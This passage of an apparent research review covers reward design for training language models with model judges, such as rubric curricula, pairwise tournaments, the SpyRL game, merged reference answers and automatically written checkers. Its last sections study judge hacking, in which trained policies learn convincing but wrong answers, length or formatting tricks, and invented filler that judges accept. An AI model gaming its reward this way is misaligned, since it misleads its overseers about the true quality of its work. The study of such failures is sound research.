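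The setup closest to self-judgment used a judge about the same size as the policy, Qwen-7B-Instruct. With this judge, rubrics raised the trained model's score by 4.7 points, more than with any larger judge. The rubrics still came from stronger models.

### Why scores bunch together

GRPO learns only from differences between the scores in a group, and this is still true when the scores come from a rubric. *QUEST* (2026), a report on training research agents, describes a judge that rated each criterion as unmet, partly met or fully met. In about half of cases, the score was close to the maximum. The report suggests that a judge tends to give high marks when it has nothing to compare an answer with.

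In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same problem when training agents on open-ended tasks such as travel planning. Scores within a group could fall between 0.8 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they had the judge score the same outputs repeatedly in an example from training, its scores for one output varied about as much as its scores for different outputs. GRPO then divides by the spread of the group's scores, which amplifies the noise. The problem gets worse as training succeeds, because the outputs become more alike and more of them approach the top of the scale. In Motwani and colleagues' fiction experiments, scores from a fixed rubric climbed almost to the maximum while the model's win rate against the original showed no consistent improvement.

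Comparisons avoid this bunching because the judge has to rank two stories even if it would give both a 9. Win rates within a group always average ½, so the rewards can't all rise toward the maximum. The judge also doesn't need a consistent idea of what a 7 means, because it only has to decide which story is better.

Comparisons can separate outputs without ranking them correctly. If a judge flips a coin for each of the 28 pairs in a group of eight, the win rates typically have a standard deviation of about 0.19, compared with 0.33 for a judge that ranks all eight consistently. So comparison rewards can vary substantially within a group even when they contain no information about quality, whereas identical scores at least show that the judge isn't distinguishing between the outputs. In the factorization of the gap, comparisons help only if they raise judge skill.

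The choice of opponent matters too. *QUEST* next tried comparing each report with one from a stronger teacher model, awarding 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The model being trained lost nearly every time, so its rewards fell towards zero. Comparing the model's outputs with each other solves this problem, because the opponents improve as the model does.

### One criterion at a time

Motwani and colleagues combined comparisons with a schedule of criteria. Their method, Rubric Curriculum RL, is the one that trained Qwen3-4B to write fiction, with win rates among eight stories as the reward and a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge. The schedule works as follows:

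1. For the first 100 steps, the judge compares stories on one criterion, whether the story does what the prompt asks.
2. A second criterion then enters, plot coherence. The judge now compares every pair on each criterion separately, and the two win rates count equally.
3. Every 100 steps another criterion enters and takes half of the total weight. The older criteria share the other half equally.

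At step 250, for example, the newest criterion is character depth, with a weight of ½, while prompt alignment and plot coherence have ¼ each. A story that wins six of its seven comparisons on character, two on plot and three on alignment gets

½ × 6/7 + ¼ × 2/7 + ¼ × 3/7 = 0.61

The same story would get only 0.52 if the three criteria counted equally. By the last phase, originality has half the weight and the other 12 criteria have 1/24 each. The judge then makes 13 × 28 = 364 comparisons for every prompt.

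The interval of 100 steps comes from an experiment in which Motwani and colleagues trained models on a single criterion for 200 steps. The models kept improving on that criterion, but the overall quality of their stories peaked at around step 100 and then declined. The schedule is meant to move on to a new criterion at about the point where further training on the current one starts to make the stories worse. Older criteria stay in the reward so that the policy doesn't lose what it has learned.

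### The dilution argument

Motwani and colleagues also give an informal mathematical argument for judging criteria separately. They assume that the judge's probability of preferring one story to another depends on the difference in quality between them. For a difference Δ on one of 13 equally weighted criteria, the probabilities are

verdict on that criterion: p = σ(β × Δ)

overall verdict: p = σ(β × (Δ/13 + the weighted differences on the other 12 criteria))

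Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, and β is the judge's sensitivity to differences in quality.

Suppose two stories differ only in their dialogue, and a judge asked about dialogue prefers the better one 55% of the time. Asked for an overall verdict, the same judge would prefer it only 50.4% of the time, because dialogue is one of 13 criteria and the difference counts for a thirteenth as much. For judgments near 50–50, halving a preference's distance from 50% quadruples the number of verdicts needed to detect it, so one overall verdict carries about 1/13², or 1/169, as much information about the dialogue as a verdict on dialogue alone. In practice the stories will also differ on the other 12 criteria, and you can't tell from a single overall verdict which difference decided it.

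The figure of 1/169 applies to one criterion, not to the story as a whole. Asking about all 13 criteria also takes 13 times as many verdicts. Under the same assumptions, 13 verdicts on separate criteria measure the stories' average quality as precisely as 13 overall verdicts do, because averaging 13 equally noisy measurements cuts the variance of the error to a thirteenth in both cases.

So the argument supports separate verdicts when training needs to concentrate on one criterion, as in a curriculum, but it doesn't show that they are a better way to judge whole stories. They would be better if a narrow question were easier to answer. The argument leaves this possibility out because it gives the judge the same sensitivity for both questions.

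### Results for stories and health advice

On FictionBench, where GPT-5.2 compares pairs of stories, the Qwen3-4B trained with the curriculum beat the original model 73.9% of the time, while a version trained on scores from a fixed rubric beat it 57.5% of the time. Averaged over five random seeds, the curriculum version's win rate kept rising past 1,000 steps and reached about 75% by step 1,300, while the fixed-rubric version's win rate leveled off early at 55–65%. The curriculum version also won 40.0% of its comparisons with the untrained Qwen3-8B, a model twice its size, up from 12.1% before training.

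For health advice, Motwani and colleagues used 13 criteria over 650 steps, introducing one every 50 steps. The model's HealthBench score improved by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% with the fixed rubric. On a subset of the test that uses only criteria that several medical professionals had validated, the score improved by 25.4%, compared with 7.5% with the fixed rubric.

Motwani and colleagues also tested comparisons and the curriculum separately. The table shows the win rate against the original model for fiction and the improvement in score for health advice.

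| Reward | Criteria | FictionBench | HealthBench | HealthBench, validated criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | All from the start | 57.5% | +8.3% | +7.5% |
| Comparisons | All from the start | 69.6% | – | – |
| Scores | Added in stages | 55.7% | +13.4% | +23.9% |
| Comparisons | Added in stages | 73.9% | +14.6% | +25.4% |

For fiction, nearly all of the gain came from comparisons. Replacing scores with comparisons added 12.1 points without the curriculum and 18.2 points with it. The curriculum added 4.3 points when the judge compared stories and nothing when it scored them. For health advice, most of the gain came from the curriculum, and comparisons added only 1.2 to 1.5 points beyond that.

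Motwani and colleagues explain the difference by how easy the criteria are to check. A judge can score whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects without seeing a second answer, because that is close to a factual question, whereas the clarity of a story's plot structure is a matter of degree. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison covers only two domains, so other differences between stories and health advice could also be responsible.

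The curriculum's benefit for fiction is less certain than the table suggests. Each FictionBench result rests on only 40 pairs of stories. GPT-5.2 judged each pair seven times, which reduces noise from the judge but not from the small sample of stories, so the 4.3-point difference could easily be chance. On the LechMazur benchmark, which tests whether stories include required elements, the version trained without the curriculum scored slightly higher (82.0 against 80.9). The curriculum had a clearer effect on variety, as measured by the policy's entropy, which is how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens. Entropy fell to 83% of its original value within 300 steps without the curriculum, but was still at 93% at the end of training with it.

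The order of the criteria seems to matter less than having a schedule. Motwani and colleagues arranged them from basic skills, such as following the prompt, to refinements such as voice and originality. On FictionBench, three random orders had win rates of 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0%, as good as the planned order or better. But on a second benchmark, Creative Writing v3, the random orders had win rates of 51.4%, 62.1% and 72.1%, compared with 69.3% for the planned one. This 20-point spread exceeds most of the differences between methods, so a single run is weak evidence for any particular design.

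Training can also shift attention between criteria according to what the model has learned, rather than on a fixed schedule. Huang and colleagues observed that models satisfy easy criteria, such as fluency, early in training, while harder ones lag. Their method estimates how close the best outputs in a group come to full marks on each criterion, then multiplies that criterion's weight by roughly the square of the remaining gap. A criterion at 50% therefore gets 25 times the weight of an equally important one at 90%. Across three models, this raised average benchmark scores by 1.4 to 2.5 points over the best fixed weights. However, the method depends on the judge's scores to tell when a criterion is nearly satisfied.

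### How far to trust the gains

Motwani and colleagues wrote the fiction rubric and drew the health criteria partly from HealthBench's own rubrics. The model therefore trained on a summary of what the health test rewards, which probably inflates its total gain on HealthBench. This has less effect on the measured difference between using scores and using comparisons under the curriculum, since both versions used the same criteria.

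The fixed rubric was also a fairly weak baseline. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, generic criteria did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. When Motwani and colleagues trained with prompt-specific rubrics on HealthBench, the improvement was 13.5%, close to the curriculum's 14.6%, though the curriculum led by much more on the validated criteria (25.4% against 10.5%). They did not run this comparison for fiction.

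Three model judges agreed that the trained model wrote better stories, but not on how much better. Its Elo rating on Creative Writing v3 rose by 577 points with GPT-5.2 as the judge, 105 with Claude 4.5 Opus and 524 with DeepSeek V3.2. These figures make both the gains and the disagreement look larger than they are. In chess, where Elo ratings originated, a player with a 577-point lead wins about 97% of the time, but GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's stories in only 69.3% of direct comparisons. The benchmark's ratings also depend on margins of victory and results against other models, and Motwani and colleagues warn that ratings from different judges aren't comparable.

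The win rates of 69.3%, 59.2% and 65.4% are easier to interpret. But Claude also gave the trained model's stories a slightly lower average score than the original model's. A model trained by comparisons may have learned to write stories that win comparisons without being much better by other standards.

The human study is the best evidence against that reading. The three annotators each judged 500 pairs without knowing which model had written which story, and the order was random. They preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time overall, and also favored them on each of six narrower questions, from coherence (61.5%) to creativity (66.5%). Longer stories had no significant advantage. The gain therefore includes qualities that human readers value.

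But the annotators didn't read any stories from the model trained on fixed-rubric scores, or from the versions with only comparisons or only the curriculum. Their preferences show that the full method works, while all the evidence that it works better than scoring comes from model judges.

### Tournaments

The number of pairs to compare rises quickly as groups grow, so Zhang and colleagues tested whether a tournament could produce a similar ranking with fewer comparisons. Their best format starts with one travel plan that the policy writes by always choosing the most probable token. The judge compares every other plan with this one, and the resulting rough ranking sets the seeds for a knockout tournament. The top seed meets the bottom seed, so that the strongest plans don't eliminate each other early. The final ranking sets the rewards, in equal steps from 1 for the winner to 0 for last place.

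The table shows how often models trained with each format beat reference plans from strong commercial models. All used groups of eight. Before reinforcement learning, the model won 16.4% of the time.

| Format | Comparisons per group | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each plan against one reference plan | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system (plans with equal records meet) | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
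| Single elimination, seeded | 14 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9% |

The seeded tournament did about as well as comparing all pairs, with half the comparisons. With groups of 16, its win rate rose to 41.8%. Training on scores, with the same judge and rubrics, gave only 16.4% or 17.2% depending on the algorithm, almost no improvement. This difference can't be attributed to comparisons alone, though, because the comparing judge also received the agent's reasoning and tool use, while the scoring judge received only the final answer.

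Two later studies tested the question more directly. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7B model to write research reports, changing only how the judge's verdicts were turned into rewards. *MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on general requests, using the same judge and number of steps in each run. The table gives their results alongside Zhang and colleagues' results for writing tasks. The rows use different tests, so they can't be compared with each other.

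| Study | Best result from scores | All pairs | Tournaments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, writing | 73.6 | – | 80.3 |
| Yang and colleagues, research reports | 50.7 | 50.6 | 46.0 to 55.1 |
| Shen and colleagues, four benchmarks | 57.9 | 61.8 to 63.0 | 57.8 to 58.6 |

Comparisons usually did better, but the results for research reports show that some of the trouble with scores lies in how training combines them. With a single overall score as the reward, the model improved at first, then fell back to its starting result of 32.1 by step 1,100. Adding up separate scores for each criterion gave 41.2. Rescaling each criterion within the group before combining the scores gave the 50.7. If every report gets 8 or 9 for clarity while scores for depth range from 3 to 9, a plain sum mostly reflects depth, and rescaling lets both criteria count.

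Shen and colleagues ran the most direct test of the two formats. Their method builds a table of how each answer did on each criterion, gives more weight to criteria that separate the answers without duplicating one another, and rewards answers whose results are close to the best in the group. Filling the table with comparisons gave an average of 63.0, versus 57.9 with scores.

This difference came mainly from two of the four benchmarks. Training on comparisons led by 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.3 points on Arena-Hard v2, which both count wins against a reference answer, but by less than 2 points each on WildBench and WritingBench. WritingBench scores answers one at a time, so its scores may bunch together and hide a real improvement. Alternatively, training on comparisons may mainly teach a model to win comparisons. The results fit either explanation, but Shen and colleagues used the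 same model to judge the training and the tests, which makes the second harder to rule out.

The studies also disagree about whether tournaments work better than comparing all pairs. Yang and colleagues found that the best tournament did, while Shen and colleagues found the opposite, and each group's own method came first. Yang and colleagues report single training runs, and their results vary erratically as the settings change. Running each tournament three times gave the best score at step 600 (52.3) but one of the lowest tournament scores at step 1,100 (47.8). Choosing the best of ten settings after seeing the results makes tournaments look better than a developer should expect.

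None of these three studies used self-judgment; their judges were larger models than the policies, such as Qwen2.5-72B for a 7B policy. Comparisons may help more when a model judges its own work, if it is worse at keeping to a consistent scale. They may also help less, if the model can't tell its own outputs apart. Motwani and colleagues' fiction results favor the first possibility.

### What comparisons cost

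Comparisons take far more computation than scores. For a group of eight outputs, scoring takes eight calls to the judge and comparing all pairs takes 28, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for one position. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, training on scores took 11.5 hours on average, compared with 88.6 hours for all pairs and 67.8 for a tournament run three times. Shen and colleagues' judge processed 0.07 billion tokens when scoring and 2 billion when comparing every pair on each criterion separately. Judging all criteria in one request cut this to 0.52 billion and lowered the average result only from 63.0 to 62.2.

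*Think Before You Score* (2026), a paper on image generation, argues for scores because comparing every pair of outputs takes more calls to the judge. With the same number of calls, a developer who uses scores can sample much larger groups, which are more likely to contain an unusually good output. The paper also points out that skipping some pairs makes an output's reward depend on which other outputs it was compared with. Its solution is to train a judge on comparisons but have it give scores during reinforcement learning, which requires developers to train a separate judge.

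Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that group size may matter more than comparing every pair. A seeded tournament among 16 travel plans led to a win rate of 41.8%, versus 32.9% for comparing all pairs among eight. The tournament takes 30 comparisons instead of 28, but the policy has to generate twice as many plans.

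## Can an open-ended task be given a checkable part?

Rubrics and comparisons can improve a model's judgment of a text, but the reward still depends on that judgment. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine judges on 150 examples in which length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead them. Without a rubric, the judges' average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54%, about what guessing would give. With a rubric, it ranged from 64% to 84%, so the judges still made many errors.

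A different approach is to change the task so that it includes a fact that the training program has on record and the model has to work out. The program can then check the model's answer against that record, as it would for an arithmetic problem.

### Hiding a fact in the task

The simplest method hides part of an existing text. *Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to cut a few important steps out of textbook answers, proofs and programs, and to write false alternatives in the same style. The model being trained has to pick the original passage from among them. One Qwen model with 4 billion weights had stopped improving on ordinary checkable problems after about 300 training steps. Further training on those problems lowered its average score by 0.79 points, while adding the new questions raised it by 2.27 points.

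This works less well for stories. The program can check whether the model picked the author's sentence, but an alternative may be just as good. The exercise also trains the model to choose a passage rather than write one. Lu and colleagues considered having the model write the missing passage, but that would have required a judge again, and models tended to solve the whole problem from scratch instead of filling the gap.

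Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, keep the writing in the exercise. RLSVR stands for reinforcement learning with self-verifiable rewards, and it has four steps:

1. The program chooses a hidden fact, such as which of several inputs to damage, and records it.
2. The model does the original task under conditions that depend on this fact.
3. The model tries to infer the fact from the outputs.
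4. The program checks the inference against its record and computes the rewards.

The four steps don't guarantee that the inference depends on how good the outputs are, so the developer has to design the exercise to make sure it does.

### The spy game

SpyRL, by Wang and colleagues, applies this recipe using a game based on *Who Is the Spy?*, a party game. Five copies of a model each summarize the same government report. Four see the whole report, while the fifth, the spy, sees a version with one continuous 20% removed. All five then read the summaries and vote on which one the spy wrote. The same game works for stories, with part of the writing prompt removed for the spy. In the mathematics version, each copy writes and solves a problem based on a source text, and the spy's text is missing 40%.

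A voter, or detector, earns 1 for naming the spy and 0 otherwise. The writers' rewards depend on the votes against them:

spy's reward = −β × (S − A)

another writer's reward = (β/4) × (S − A) − λ × (V − A)

S is the number of votes against the spy, V is the number against the writer in question, and A is the average number against the four fully informed writers. The developer sets β and λ.

Suppose both are 1, the spy gets three votes, and one informed writer gets the other two. A is then 0.5. The spy's reward is −2.5, the reward for the informed writer with two votes is 0.625 − 1.5 = −0.875, and the other three writers each receive 0.625 + 0.5 = 1.125. These rewards add up to zero, as they always do, so a habit that all five writers share can't raise the total.

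The spy has the harder job and would usually score worse even if it wrote well. The program therefore subtracts a running average for each role, so a spy who attracts fewer votes than spies usually do gets a positive signal. With this correction, Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on seven reasoning benchmarks rose from 41.4% to 50.4%, but without it, accuracy fell to 37.5%.

Training also alternates between writing and detecting. It switches to writing once the detectors find the spy about 90% of the time and rarely abstain, and back to detecting when the detectors' error rate reaches 40% or they abstain half the time. Alternating raised the average on five mathematics benchmarks from 42.4% to 50.8%, but when Wang and colleagues updated the writers and detectors together, the average fell to 35.3%. They argue that weak detectors give the writers misleading rewards early on, and the writers' poor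 outputs then teach the detectors little.

The spy's recorded identity can be used to check only the detectors' answers. The writers' reward is still a count of model opinions, and there is no correct answer about which of the four informed writers deserves suspicion, since they all saw the same input. SpyRL therefore trains the judge on a question with a known answer and relies on that skill carrying over to judging quality.

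### Results for summaries, stories and mathematics

Wang and colleagues compared SpyRL with R-Zero and Absolute Zero, two methods that train a model on problems it sets for itself. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred each model's writing to the untrained model's, and each model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and two broader reasoning benchmarks. The story results are for WritingPrompts, a collection of story ideas.

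| Model and training | Summaries | Stories | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 51.7% | 51.2% | 41.4% |
| R-Zero | 51.9% | 48.8% | 43.7% |
| Absolute Zero | 61.5% | 54.0% | 45.8% |
| SpyRL | 73.9% | 81.3% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 51.8% | 51.5% | 47.7% |
| R-Zero | 51.5% | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| Absolute Zero | 59.0% | 56.4% | 51.1% |
| SpyRL | 75.4% | 76.5% | 53.9% |

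R-Zero and Absolute Zero are weak baselines for writing, because both rely on problems with checkable answers. A better comparison is with models trained on rubric scores from a larger judge. In 59.3% of comparisons, GPT-4o preferred SpyRL's stories to those of a model trained with Qwen3.5-27B as the judge. Against a model trained with GPT-4o as the judge, SpyRL won 48.9%, roughly a tie. That is a good result for SpyRL, since GPT-4o also judged the test, which could have favored the model it had trained, and SpyRL avoided about $900 in judging costs. But the rubric-trained models had only 50 iterations of training, half as many as SpyRL's standard run.

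Human readers also preferred SpyRL's stories. Ten doctoral students ranked anonymous responses to 400 prompts, written by the untrained Qwen3-4B and the three trained versions. They ranked SpyRL's story above the untrained model's for 80.0% of the WritingPrompts items and 85.0% of the items from a second benchmark, WritingBench. Against Absolute Zero, the figures were 74.0% and 72.0%. Only one student read each set of responses, so the study couldn't measure how far readers agreed. It also didn't include summaries or the rubric-trained models.

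### Is avoiding suspicion the same as writing well?

A summary that omits a major finding is worse, and it also raises the suspicion that its writer never saw the finding. To test whether suspicion and low quality go together more generally, Wang and colleagues ran 100 games with summaries and 100 with stories, and had GPT-4o rank the five outputs in each game. Writers who received more votes had worse average ranks.

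This check is less informative than it looks because the spy alone could produce the pattern by writing worse and attracting most of the votes. A stronger test would leave out the spy and measure whether votes correlate with quality among the four informed writers, whose outputs the method is supposed to improve.

The instructions for the story detectors are a bigger complication. Wang and colleagues told the detectors to look for stories that were off-theme, shallow, poorly constructed or uncreative, which is effectively a rubric, so the votes were partly direct judgments of quality. The same instructions describe a spy who received no writing prompt at all, whereas in the paper's main description the spy is missing only 20% of the prompt. If the spy had no prompt, staying on topic would help a writer avoid suspicion.

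It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement in stories comes from the hidden identity. Wang and colleagues trained a version without a spy but report its results only for mathematics, where it reached 71.6% on MATH-500, compared with 79.5% for the full game. The clearest evidence for the spy's value comes from a task whose answers could already be checked. A useful comparison for stories would keep the voting and the written criteria but give every player the same prompt.

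The game can't reward some qualities of good writing. If all five writers use the same stale metaphor, for example, none of them looks less informed than the others. The game may also favor summaries crammed with detail, because a detector may mistake the sensible omission of a minor point for missing information. Novelty was among the qualities that improved most, even though the instructions tell detectors that informed writers tend to converge, which could make an original interpretation of a prompt look suspicious. The students preferred SpyRL to the untrained model on novelty in 80.0% of WritingPrompts comparisons.

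The game also creates shortcuts. A writer can mention an obscure detail only to show that it saw the whole input. A spy can earn a better reward by inventing plausible material to fill the gap in its input, which is undesirable behavior in a model that summarizes reports. Detectors with the full report may catch an invention, but only if they compare it with the source. Wang and colleagues evaluated summaries using GPT-4o's preferences and ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording with a reference summary, but neither isolates factual accuracy.

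Other checks ease narrower concerns. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a judge from a different company, preferred the trained Qwen3-4B's WritingPrompts stories 81.8% of the time, close to GPT-4o's figure. Hiding 40% of a report instead of 20% made little difference. Skills carried over weakly between the two kinds of writing. A model trained on summaries beat the untrained model at stories in 59.1% of comparisons. A model trained on the mathematics game won only 40.9%, so the game doesn't improve writing unless its task involves writing.

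### Merging attempts into a reference answer

Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Compute as Teacher*, construct a reference answer from the model's own attempts. For a health question, one training step works like this:

1. The policy writes eight answers.
2. A frozen copy of the starting model reads all eight, without seeing the question, and merges them into a new answer.
3. The frozen copy turns the merged answer into at least five yes-or-no criteria, such as whether an answer recommends seeing a doctor.
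4. GPT-4o checks each of the eight answers against the criteria. An answer's reward is the share it meets, so four out of five earns 0.8.

For mathematics, an attempt earns 1 if its final answer matches the merged one. The program can check whether the two match, but not whether the merged answer is right. The merged answer is therefore a less reliable reference to check against than the spy's identity, and training on it helps only if merging produces a better answer than the typical attempt.

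Merging can produce a right answer that most or all of the attempts missed, when the attempts make different mistakes. In one problem about complex numbers, all eight attempts were wrong, but the errors were in different calculations. The frozen copy identified them and reached the right answer. This happened on about 1% of the MATH-500 problems. More often, the merged answer corrected a majority. Qwen3-4B's merged answers differed from the most common answer on 4.8% of problems and were right in 86.3% of those cases. The model improved from 79% to 80% with only one attempt to read, but reached 85% with eight.

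On HealthBench, merging a model's answers worked better than having the model pick the best one. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, scored 0.36 with a single answer, 0.37 with the answer it judged best of eight, and 0.42 with the merged answer. Selection can never do better than the best attempt, but merging can combine one answer's warning about side effects with another's question about symptoms. The generation-verification gap measures gains from selection and reweighting, so it doesn't capture gains from merging.

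Like majority voting, merging does little to correct errors that the attempts share. If all eight answers give the same wrong dose, that dose may even become a criterion in the rubric, and if all eight overlook a warning sign, the rubric is likely to omit it. By the end of training, the attempts had become so alike that the merged answers were hardly better than the policy's single answers.

Training with rubrics made from merged answers raised HealthBench scores from 0.35 to 0.43 for Gemma, from 0.39 to 0.43 for Qwen3-4B, and from 0.29 to 0.38 for Llama 3.1 8B. These rubrics worked about as well as physicians' rubrics, which led to scores of 0.39 for Gemma and 0.40 for Llama, and an equal score for Qwen. The yes-or-no format contributed a lot. When the judge instead decided whether each attempt was equivalent to the merged answer, training lowered Llama's score from 0.29 to 0.18.

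The method still needs outside help. GPT-4o applied the rubrics during training and also scored the test, so the policy may have learned some of GPT-4o's preferences. In a separate experiment with Llama 3.1 8B as the policy, the trained policy scored 0.48 when an untrained copy of the same model served as the judge and 0.54 when a 70B model did. Jayalath and colleagues also penalized health answers longer than 750 tokens to stop the policy from earning rewards by writing longer answers.

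### Writing checkers for tasks that have none

Some open-ended tasks produce results that a program can inspect. An AI agent that changes a booking alters a database, and one that repairs software produces code that can be run. These tasks often lack a checker because writing one by hand takes a lot of work. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a model write the checkers.

Veritas is a coding agent that writes checkers, with three additions: a list of the evidence each checker can use, a library of 19,603 rules from fields such as finance and law, and nine principles for writing checkers. It works from the task and the starting state of the environment, without a correct solution or any attempts at the task. Where possible, its checkers rely on the final state of the environment rather than on what the agent being checked says it did. In one banking task, an ordinary coding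 agent's checker accepted a run because the customer had given a date of birth in the conversation. The Veritas checker correctly rejected the run because the database contained no record of an identity check.

The table shows how well the checkers agreed with the benchmarks' official verdicts, which Zhang and colleagues had first screened for errors. The measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Missing verdicts count as errors. The model GLM-5.2 wrote all the checkers.

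| Benchmark | Tasks | Best of seven ordinary agents | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service (τ²-bench) | 58 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 138 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 33 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Scientific computing (TB-Science) | 39 | 0.47 | 0.55 |

The leads are small, given that two runs of the same ordinary agent on the customer-service tasks differed by 0.08. In tests with three other models, Veritas beat the model vendor's own agent with two of them and mostly lost to it with the third.

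One of Veritas's best checkers built a known answer into the task of writing a program that locates damage in a metal plate from ultrasonic signals. The only available recording came from an undamaged plate. An ordinary agent's checker tested only whether the program returned a valid position, so it accepted a placeholder that always returned the plate's center. Veritas's checker simulated damage at three chosen points and required answers within 3 cm of each. It rejected the placeholder and accepted the reference solution.

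The most common error was rejecting correct work. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas's checkers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions but rejected 89% of the damaged outputs that the official tests also reject. Official checkers tend to make the opposite error, accepting incorrect work. In DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks, 36 of 106 official checkers gave full marks to a solution with a piece removed.

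An overly strict checker is hard to fix without a correct solution to test it against. Veritas can rewrite a checker that accepts the untouched starting state, but it can't test whether the checker would accept good work. *UI-Mate* (2026), a report on training agents to operate software, describes automatically written checkers that must reject the starting state and accept a reference end state. The second requirement catches some overly strict checkers, but it requires producing the end state first.

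Strict checkers could still be useful for training. Veritas's acceptance rates on Terminal-Bench give a J of at least 0.34, and in Rad and colleagues' model any positive J leads to improvement, though more slowly than with a perfect checker. But Rad and colleagues assume that the checker's error rates are the same on every task. A checker that tests for the wrong output may reject every correct attempt at its task. The language model then either learns nothing from that task or learns to produce the wrong output. Zhang and colleagues have not yet used their checkers in a self-improvement loop, so it is unknown whether closer agreement with official verdicts produces better models.

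## What happens when a model learns to please its own judge?

A judge's accuracy depends on the outputs it evaluates, and training changes those outputs. Suppose a model answers a hard prompt correctly 1% of the time. Another 5% of its answers are wrong but convincing, and the other 94% are obviously wrong. A judge that accepts the correct and the convincing answers and rejects the rest is right 95% of the time. If training removes everything the judge rejects, one answer in six will be correct and the other five will be convincing errors. The judge will accept them all, so its accuracy will fall to 17% even though the judge has not changed.

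The model has still improved, from 1% correct answers to 17%. But every answer now passes the judge and earns the same reward, so more training can't separate the correct answers from the wrong but convincing ones. If the judge scores the wrong ones even slightly higher, more training will eliminate the correct answers too.

A simple arithmetic error can get past a model judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen models on school mathematics with other models as frozen judges. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The trained model correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The judge, a Qwen model several times larger than the trained one, accepted the answer.

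Training can also lead a model to produce outputs unlike those the judge learned to assess. Wang and colleagues argue in their survey of reward hacking that superficial features such as length, formatting or an authoritative tone then dominate the score. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found that policies exploited judges only on hard prompts. In all 12 main runs where this happened, the policy first exploited the error with the highest product of two rates, how often the policy made it and how often the judge accepted it.

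### An audit with hidden answers

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) measured how far a model's verdicts can diverge from the truth. In each of two rounds, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K problems and judged them without seeing the correct answers. Zhou then used DPO to train it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. The model had to answer in a fixed format without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low. Zhou tested it on 1,319 new problems, using an answer key that was not used in judging or training.

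The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed near 0.20. Zhou used a task with hidden answers because, without them, this would have looked like a great success. The wrong answers that the judge accepted became shorter on average, with a clean layout and faulty arithmetic. The answers themselves had become more convincing, because when Zhou gave the original, frozen judge the wrong answers to 128 of the problems, it accepted 65% of those written before training and 89% of those written after.

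Rad and colleagues use J for the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong ones accepted. J fell from 0.31 to 0.06. A positive J should improve the policy, but accuracy did not rise. One reason may be that this setup could teach the model little mathematics whatever the reward, since a control run that trained on the true answers in the same way raised accuracy by only 3 points. The flat accuracy is therefore weak evidence against self-judgment. The rise in the pass rate is stronger evidence, because it did not happen when the true answers supplied the reward.

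Other judges accepted many of the same errors. The table shows the share of the policy's wrong answers that each judge accepted in the training run where the effect was smallest.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

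Across three runs, the last figure averaged 65%. If the three judges' mistakes were independent, only 47% of the wrong answers in this run would have passed all three. A system such as Weaver, which assumes independent errors, may therefore be less reliable on the outputs of a policy trained this way. Using the three judges together as the reward had a worse result, raising the share of wrong answers that all three accepted from 41% to 73%. A fourth judge not used in training also accepted more wrong answers.

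The failure doesn't always occur. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose clearly in three of five runs and stayed level or fell slightly in the other two.

Wang found a similar pattern with GRPO, using judges that were mostly larger than the policy. Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 points, while the share of answers the judge accepted rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. Better judges limited the damage. The larger policy's accuracy began and ended at 61% with a 7-billion-weight Qwen judge, but fell to 43% with a 1.5-billion-weight judge. Training on true answers raised that policy's accuracy by about 5 points, so it could have improved with a better reward.

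### How large the overstatement can be

The difference between the pass rate and the accuracy is the amount by which a judge overstates a policy's performance. Let false acceptances be the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and false rejections the share of correct answers that it rejects. The answers that pass are the correct ones that the judge doesn't reject, plus the wrong ones that it accepts:

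pass rate = accuracy × (1 − false rejections) + (1 − accuracy) × false acceptances

Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives

overstatement = (1 − accuracy) × false acceptances − accuracy × false rejections

After training, about 20% of Qwen3-4B's answers were correct. The judge accepted 91% of the wrong answers and rejected about 3.5% of the correct ones. The formula gives 0.80 × 0.91 − 0.20 × 0.035 = 0.72, close to the average of 0.74 over the three runs.

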